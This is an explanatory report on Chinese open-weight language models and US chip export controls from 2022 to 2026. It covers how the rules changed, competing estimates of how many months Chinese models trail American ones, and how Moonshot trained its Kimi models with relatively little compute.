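# Chinese open-weight AI models and US chip export controls

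## What are Chinese open-weight models, and what do US chip controls restrict?

Chinese open-weight AI models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, that companies in China train and publish for anyone to download. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run such models. Over the same period, Chinese labs, many of which started by building on Meta's Llama, an American model, have come to publish some of the most widely used open models in the world. People disagree about whether the restrictions slowed these labs, partly because they mean different things by "slowed" and partly because the US government has changed the restrictions almost every year.

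### Weights and openness

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which then determine the model's output for a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), so the developer can monitor, filter or cut off use. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights as a file. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model where the developer can't monitor its use, or train it further for a purpose the developer never considered.

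*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes openness as a gradient. Few developers release their training data and code along with the weights, which many people require before calling a model "open source". Licences also differ. DeepSeek's licence for V3, released in December 2024, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but the company released R1 a month later under the permissive MIT licence.

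It is hard to measure how far these models have spread because nobody has a central record of what people run on their own machines. The usual proxy is activity on Hugging Face, the main site for hosting open models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of newly uploaded derivative models (adaptations of someone else's published model) were based on Chinese models. Downloads are a poor guide to use, but the share of derivatives suggests that developers are building on these models and not just trying them.

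Most leading Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token, the word-piece in which a model reads and writes. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Such a model therefore has both a total and an active parameter count, and Alibaba puts both in the name. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion, about 9%, are active for any one token.

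The two sizes govern different costs. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and training it takes about 6, so that

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Qwen3-235B-A22B needs less than a tenth of the arithmetic per token that a dense model with 235 billion parameters would need. Its design saves much less memory. The next token may use different experts, so the operator has to keep all 235 billion parameters readily accessible. Chip rules can affect either computing power or memory.

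### The developers

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Five of them come up most often:

- Moonshot AI, a startup, makes the Kimi models, whose strengths are coding and the use of software tools.
- DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and so set off the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US history, Nvidia's.
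- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family, which overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded on Hugging Face.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax is another of the startups that the Chinese technology press calls "tigers", a group that also includes Moonshot and Z.ai.

These companies have quite different resources. Alibaba owns a cloud business and can maintain a range of models in many sizes. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less compute, and each concentrates on a single flagship model, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. A chip shortage may affect a company with its own data centres differently from a startup that rents them.

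Moonshot's models are a convenient yardstick because they come out every few months. Kimi K2 appeared in July 2025, followed by K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before answering, in November 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, among the most of any open-weight model. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes, about the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips, so although anyone can download K3, few can run it.

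A model's "release date" can also be ambiguous. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. The eleven-day gap is small but not negligible when analysts measure the distance between Chinese and American models in months.

### What labs use compute for

Compute is the amount of computation that goes into a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Labs use compute in three ways.

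Training produces the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, defines training broadly. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' bulletins, BIS defines it as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimisation algorithms evaluate the outputs and improve performance.

Researchers run experiments before and during the final training run. They train many small models to find out which design, data mix and settings are worth trying at full size, and some of the larger attempts fail. The published model does not directly reflect this compute, and outsiders seldom learn how much was used.

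Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The computing power it needs grows with the number of users and the length of the answers, so a model that reasons at length before replying needs more.

Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard late stage of training, the model generates many attempted solutions, and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so a lab short of inference chips may also train more slowly.

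Training and inference also need different hardware. A large training run connects thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it depends heavily on the speed of the links between them. Inference can run on many separate, smaller groups of chips, and is often limited by how fast a chip reads its own memory. When Washington decided to allow H200 sales, Albergotti (2025) wrote in *The biggest fear in the AI race* that Chinese firms would still trail American ones in building the huge clusters that train the most powerful models, but could sell inference on lesser chips. Which use the controls hinder most therefore depends partly on whether regulators cap arithmetic speed, link speed or memory speed.

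### The controls, 2022 to 2026

Under US export controls, BIS puts a product on a control list, and sellers must apply for a licence to ship it to a given destination. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case review", BIS weighs each application. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology, so they affect the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A separate list, the Entity List, names companies that face their own restrictions.

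The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes restrictions on advanced chips, supercomputers and the means of making advanced chips in China. To hold back domestic substitutes, the controls required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories. Under the 2022 rules, whether an AI chip was restricted depended on both its processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links.

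The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route on 17 October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new threshold for performance density, which is performance relative to chip area. The density threshold stops sellers from supplying the same computing power in smaller chips. The 2023 rules also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, such as a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

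Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. It does arithmetic at about a seventh of the speed of an H200 but reads its memory more than four-fifths as fast, so it is weak for training but respectable for inference. According to NVIDIA (2025), the US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Commentators usually call this the H20 ban. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and The Wire China (2025) reported that the administration reversed the ban on the H20 and on AMD's comparable MI308 in August. The reversal did little for supply at first. By early 2026 Nvidia had earned about $60 million from the H20 under the August licences, compared with $4.6 billion in the part of a single quarter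 before the ban.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed, moving such chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Nvidia's standard data-centre chips of the newer Blackwell generation have a TPP far above the limit.

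The conditions cap shipments of a product to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers, bar exports that would delay American orders, and require an independent laboratory in the United States to test each shipment, which it may do by sample. The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, Washington had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies but Beijing had yet to approve the imports.

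In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But according to the National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), the rule had also moved the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies, including those foreign subsidiaries, into a different part of the regulations, and some exporters could take the pause to cover that requirement too. On 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance stating that the pause did not cover it and that the licence requirement had applied since November 2023. Some accounts call this the June guidance because much of the press coverage came that month. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, found that lawyers treated it as a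 clarification more than a new curb, although Beijing criticised it.

The lawyers seem to be right about the law, but many chips may still have been shipped in the intervening year. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a single anonymous industry source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips were shipped through the gap. Nvidia maintained that it could not have shipped them because the Commerce Department had imposed the licence requirement on it by letter. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. Estimates of Chinese labs' compute based on what the rules allowed may therefore be too low.

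Remote access to chips stayed largely unrestricted until late 2026. It means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre, often in a third country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that such services fall outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In May 2025 BIS warned data-centre operators about training models for Chinese companies, but only where the operators knew of a use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A general restriction took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires licences for chips in data centres that rent out significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Every Kimi model up to K3 came out before that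 date.

### What officials wanted

In 2022 and 2023, BIS gave military reasons for the controls. Officials argued that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and surveil its own citizens. But the licence requirement covered every buyer in the country, including civilian firms, and in 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo pointed to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian technology is supposed to serve the armed forces. The controls also had a wider aim from the start. At a briefing six days after the first rules, BIS repeated a phrase from Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies (Arnold & Porter, 2022).

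The second Trump administration had a different theory when it moved to allow H200 sales to China. White House officials told Albergotti that Chinese buyers would stay about 18 months behind the state of the art in chips, would keep developing on Nvidia's software, and would have less reason to build alternatives with Huawei. On this theory, selling chips to China slows its chip industry. Chinese AI models might well improve faster under such a policy, and the administration could still consider it a success.

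None of these aims is specifically about open-weight models. If a Chinese startup publishes a strong model, that is a problem for a policy of keeping the largest possible lead, but it is little evidence of whether the Chinese military has the computing power it wants.

### Four meanings of "slowing"

Suppose a lab plans a training run that would take 10,000 chips 60 days, but it can get only 5,000. It can train the same model in 120 days and release it later, or stop after 60 days with half the compute and release a weaker model. It can also take chips from its paying users, or take them from its researchers and cancel experiments. Efficiency gains may make the choice easier, but the lab still has to choose, and the four options have effects in different directions.

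| Outcome | What an outsider can observe | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later release date | The date on which the model or its weights appear | Labs also delay for commercial reasons or to run more tests |
| Weaker model on release | Scores on tests, preferably independent ones | A model can do well on common tests and badly elsewhere |
| Less capacity to serve users | Prices, usage limits, waiting times, suspended sign-ups | A sudden rush of customers looks the same as a shortage of chips |
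| Fewer experiments | Almost nothing, apart from what staff and company documents disclose | A lab that skips experiments may still publish on schedule |

The figure usually cited, the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones, combines the first two outcomes and omits the others. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the controls. That would require comparing a Chinese lab with the same lab given free access to chips, which nobody can observe. Chinese models might trail because their developers lack money or experience, even without the controls. A lab that has caught up may still have been slowed if it would otherwise have been ahead.

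Publishing the weights makes the third outcome partly independent of the others. When the developer of a closed model runs short of inference chips, its users cannot get that model elsewhere. If Moonshot runs short, a cloud company in another country can download K3 and serve it on its own hardware. Moonshot then loses revenue, but the model remains available to everyone else.

A lab that tests half as many ideas this year may still publish a good model, perhaps by adopting methods that others have already proved. The loss would show only in later models, which would lack the improvements the lab failed to discover.

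## How far behind the best US models are Chinese open-weight models?

Most estimates from the year to October 2026 put Chinese models three to eight months behind US models. Analysts usually measure a Chinese model's capability, find the first US model that reached the same level, and count the months between the two release dates. These estimates are often quoted in arguments about export controls, but they vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the choice of tests.

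### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses many because the best models soon solve nearly all of any single benchmark, which then can't separate them. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its ECI. This puts all models on the same scale, with easy benchmarks helping to place the weak models and hard benchmarks the strong ones.

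Take Kimi K2.5, which came out on 27 January 2026. Epoch AI puts it at 148.2. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April 2025, just short of that, and GPT-5 reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025. If GPT-5 counts as the first US model at K2.5's level, then

lag = 27 January 2026 − 7 August 2025 = 173 days ≈ 5.7 months.

The lag estimate is less precise than its decimal point implies. If K2.5 had scored one point lower on the index, it would have matched o3 instead, and the lag would have been 9.4 months. Epoch's uncertainty interval for K2.5 runs from 145.1 to 154.6. Some of that error probably affects all models alike, since the intervals for GPT-5 and its rivals are lopsided in the same direction. The comparison may therefore be more reliable than either score on its own, but it is still not precise enough to distinguish a five-month lag from a seven-month one.

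When K2.5 was released, it scored 5.5 points below GPT-5.2 (153.7) and less than two points below Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 5.5-point gap equals about 4.7 months of progress.

Matching a Chinese model to an older US model doesn't show how much the best US models have improved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same method to a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points.

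### What the testers found

Of the regular estimates of the gap, Epoch AI's averages are the lowest. In October 2025, Epoch put the best open-weight models three months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a gap of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January 2026. Both estimates compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but this makes little difference in 2026 because the leading open models are Chinese. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8.

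Epoch's average of four months looks low compared with its own scores. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap equals nearly seven months. K2.6, released in April 2026, matches Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Epoch's average must depend on other models or on a different rule for what counts as a match, and it is safer to treat four months as the low end of a range.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the gap in hacking skills only. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest require ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro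 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open model, and DeepSeek was further behind on this test. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

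The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from December 2025, CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI gave no figure in months, and its scores show why one would have been awkward to give:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
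|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 56.2% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 83.8% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| SMT 2025 (student mathematics contest) | 93.1% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 82.3% |

K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on the mathematics contest in the table, but on CAISI's other mathematics contest, OTIS-AIME 2025, it scored 84.3% to GPT-5's 91.9%. It also scored lower than Opus 4, which was more than five months older, on software repair, and lower than even OpenAI's open-weight model on hacking contests.

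CAISI also tested K2 Thinking for censorship by asking it politically sensitive questions and measuring the share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, as high as for the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, a version of DeepSeek R1. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. K2 Thinking was also downloaded far less than R1, with a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after release.

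For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, CAISI (2026) did publish a lag, about eight months. The calculation uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that rates students and exam questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

On CAISI's scale, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full set of successes and failures, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14,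 so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The older model with the closest score to V4 Pro was GPT-5, from August 2025.

In its technical paper, DeepSeek puts V4 Pro 3 to 6 months behind the best models, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. That is a larger gap than the company's benchmark table might suggest. CAISI found that on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with US models only two months older.

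Two months later the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking. AISI, using a different set of tasks, had also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short ones, so the four-month lag is better corroborated than any other figure for a Chinese model.

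### Kimi K3 and K3.1

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that K3, which opened to users on 16 July 2026, trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In Moonshot's own results for eight coding tests, K3 came first on two, second on five and third on one. On FrontierSWE, it scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Fable 5 and 71.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the full version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 to Fable 5's 53.3.

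Moonshot did not run all the models under the same conditions. It often tested K3 in its own coding program, but ran rivals in other programs or took their scores from public leaderboards. On at least one test, when Fable 5 refused a request on policy grounds, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. These differences may not matter much. On the one benchmark where Moonshot reports K3's scores in two programs, they were 67.5 and 67.3.

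Independent results broadly support Moonshot's claims. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its index, which put it third and made it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. GPT-5.5 appeared on 23 April 2026, so K3's lag on this index is just under three months, or just over three if one counts to the promised release of the weights on 27 July. The lag is even shorter if it is measured strictly from the first US model to score at least 57. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* lists Opus 4.8 at 56, so that first model may be Fable 5, which came out in June, and the lag would be about a month. Few people who have used both models would accept that figure, and Moonshot itself admits to a noticeable gap in user experience.

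K3 also did well on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which produces what users see on screen. It came ninth on general text, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Artificial Analysis found that K3 was clearly worse than K2.6 in one respect, with a hallucination rate of 51% on its knowledge test, up from 39%.

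Dean Ball, who has a stake in the matter because he works on strategy at OpenAI, thought K3 was as good in coding sessions as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026 (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). That would put K3 roughly four to six months behind.

The only results so far for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, are Moonshot's own. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the model as K3 with further training and says that Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November 2026. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of unsupervised work at a command line, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On a computer-aided design test, K3.1 Pro trailed both American models by more than three percentage points. Moonshot also reports that the hallucination rate fell from 23.4% in K3 to 8.3% in K3.1 Pro. Its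 figure for K3 is less than half of what Artificial Analysis measured on a different test, a good reason to wait for outside results on K3.1 Pro.

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two narrower estimates from the autumn of 2026, one on reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and one on hacking. With those added, the published figures look like this:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
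|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models, many benchmarks | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, some tests unpublished | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and on hacking | 6 and 4 months |
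| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Kimi K3, taking GPT-5.5 as its match | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture photos | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lower estimates of the gap tend to come from public tests. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and a lab can also train on tasks that resemble the benchmark without copying it. Either will raise the score by more than the underlying ability. CAISI built and never published PortBench, which tests how well models translate software from one programming language to another. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The same three models were much closer on the public SWE-bench Verified, scoring 75%, 87% and 81%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. *How far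 behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Tuning is only part of the explanation, because some public tests have also become too easy. GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all score above 95% on the mathematics contests that CAISI uses, so those tests would show almost no gap even if the real one were large. K3 is also an exception to the pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second only to Fable 5 on a fully private set of long office tasks. If K3's public scores were mainly due to tuning, it should have ranked lower on those tasks.

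The measured gap also depends on which tasks are tested. K3, for example, was first at web design but well behind at hacking when the British and American institutes tested it jointly in July. An index combines such uneven results into one number, which depends on how many tests of each kind its makers happened to include. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, may be one cause of the unevenness.

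Scores also depend on how testers run the models. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. According to the LessWrong analysis, people with private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and poor hosting may make the models look worse than they are. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud hardware it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

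All these methods date a US model from its release, but some US models are never fully released. Anthropic limits Mythos 5, the model on which Fable 5 is based, to a small group of companies (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). CAISI had access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. An index of publicly available models leaves out the part of the US lead that comes from restricted models. Washington can also shorten the apparent lag by restricting releases. It temporarily put export controls on Fable 5 and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, and outsiders do not know how good those are, but the known cases suggest that public comparisons understate the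 US lead.

### Has the lag shrunk since 2024?

It has probably shrunk since the first half of 2024, and since early 2025 there has been no clear trend.

The evidence for the earlier period is fairly solid. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, an independent set of machine-learning tasks. The first to do so was Meta's Llama-3-405B, an American model, so this lag is weak evidence about Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully match it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on outside data, also found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months.

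After that, the series disagree on whether the gap grew or shrank. Epoch's average rose from three months to four. AISI's range for hacking fell from 6–10 months, for open models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months in July 2026, but Epoch's figure for hacking in October 2026 was 6–7 months. AISI had warned that its result might not last, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and it was unclear whether open models would repeat them. CFR saw no sign in DeepSeek V4 that the gap was closing and thought it might be widening. K3, a few months later, is the best single piece of evidence that the gap is closing. Testers' estimates for the same few months differ by at least as much as any of these changes, so a real change of a month or two could easily go unnoticed.

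Moonshot gained 6 points on Epoch's index in about five and a half months, between K2 Thinking in November 2025 and K2.6 in April 2026. That is a pace of 13 points a year, while the top US models were gaining 14 on the same index. These similar rates are consistent with a steady lag, although two models from one company are weak evidence about China as a whole.

Even if the lag in months stays the same, the gap in ability can grow when progress speeds up. Epoch estimates that progress among models that don't reason at length is only 6 points a year. At that pace, a model four months behind would be 2 points behind. At 14 points a year, it would be almost 5 points behind.

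## How did Chinese labs train strong models with less compute?

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Moonshot trained it with roughly 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, about an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Better algorithms explain part of the difference. Moonshot could also learn from what other labs had already tried, and Anthropic accuses it of training on Claude's answers. Training costs cover only the last step in building a model, but critics of the export controls cite such low costs as proof that the controls have failed.

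### The training bill for K2.5

Moonshot has published both numbers that the rule of thumb needs. According to its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2.5 grew out of K2. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot took a copy of K2 from near the end of its training and continued with about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, followed by 0.7 trillion tokens of longer and higher-quality material. The total is about 31 trillion tokens, so

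training compute ≈ 6 × 32.6 billion × 31 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Half of that is K2's own training, which Moonshot had finished by July 2025.

The estimate is somewhat low. The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Attention takes more compute as texts get longer, but K2 and K2.5 did most of their training on passages of 4,096 tokens, and the figures in *Kimi K2* for longer texts imply that attention adds only about 8% at that length. The bigger omission is reinforcement learning, for which Moonshot gives no total. Epoch's figure for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, does include it. Even if reinforcement learning doubled K2.5's total, Grok 4 would still have used about forty times as much compute. But Grok 4's training run was exceptionally large, and most American labs don't disclose how much compute they use.

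Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia's H800, which can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips never sustain their peak speed in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data. At 40% of peak,

6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 4.2 million GPU-hours.

With 4,000 chips, that takes a little over six weeks.

Forty per cent may be optimistic for this chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for the main stage of training on H800s, partly because the links between those chips are slow. At those rates, K2.5 needed 4.8 to 11.2 million GPU-hours, or seven to seventeen weeks on 4,000 chips. They also assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, which would put the cost between $7 million and $34 million.

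### More learning per operation

K2 has 384 experts and uses 8 of them for each token. Moonshot calls the ratio of the two, 48, the model's sparsity. Extra experts give the model more room to store what it learns. To measure the effect, Moonshot trained small models with different numbers of experts but the same number of active parameters, and so the same arithmetic per token. It then compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. According to *Kimi K2*, a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than 16 and 1.15 times less than 32.

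The returns from adding experts diminish quickly. DeepSeek V3 activates 8 of its 256 experts, a sparsity of 32, and K2's extra experts saved only about 13% of the compute compared with a design like that. Moonshot measured the gain on runs of around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, thousands of times smaller than K2's, so it may differ at full size.

Sparse models are harder to run because their experts sit on different chips, and each token's data has to travel to the experts the router picks, which is awkward on H800s. Moonshot's software hides much of the delay by sending one batch of data while the chips work on another, and it reduces traffic by spreading the experts over small groups of chips. The same set-up works on any multiple of 32 servers with eight chips each. *Kimi K2* explains that the resources available for training often change, which suggests that Moonshot could not count on a fixed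 cluster.

The optimiser, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, also affects how much the model learns from each token. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each weight separately. Moonshot adopted an existing alternative, Muon, which works on whole matrices of weights and evens out the changes so that a few strong directions don't dominate. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon did substantially better than AdamW with the same compute and data.

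Muon had a flaw at larger scale. A model computes attention by giving each token a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of earlier tokens, then mixes their values according to the scores. In a test model with 9 billion active parameters, the scores soon passed 1,000, a level at which training often becomes unstable. Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, looks at the highest score S in each attention head (one of many copies of the mechanism that run in parallel). If S exceeds a threshold τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the software computes

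γ = τ / S

and, in the simplest case, multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ. The scores then shrink by a factor of γ. Moonshot calls the combination MuonClip. K2 got through all 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its loss. Spikes matter to a lab with few chips, because engineers may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the work.

Moonshot also got more out of its data by having a language model rewrite texts in different styles. Models need to see a fact several times to learn it, but repeating the same text leads them to memorise the wording. Moonshot tested the rewriting on an early version of K2, using SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over one rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions. The number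 of passes was the same each time, so the gain required no extra training, although rewriting the texts also takes compute. Moonshot rewrote each of its large text collections at most twice, so K2 probably got less than the full benefit.

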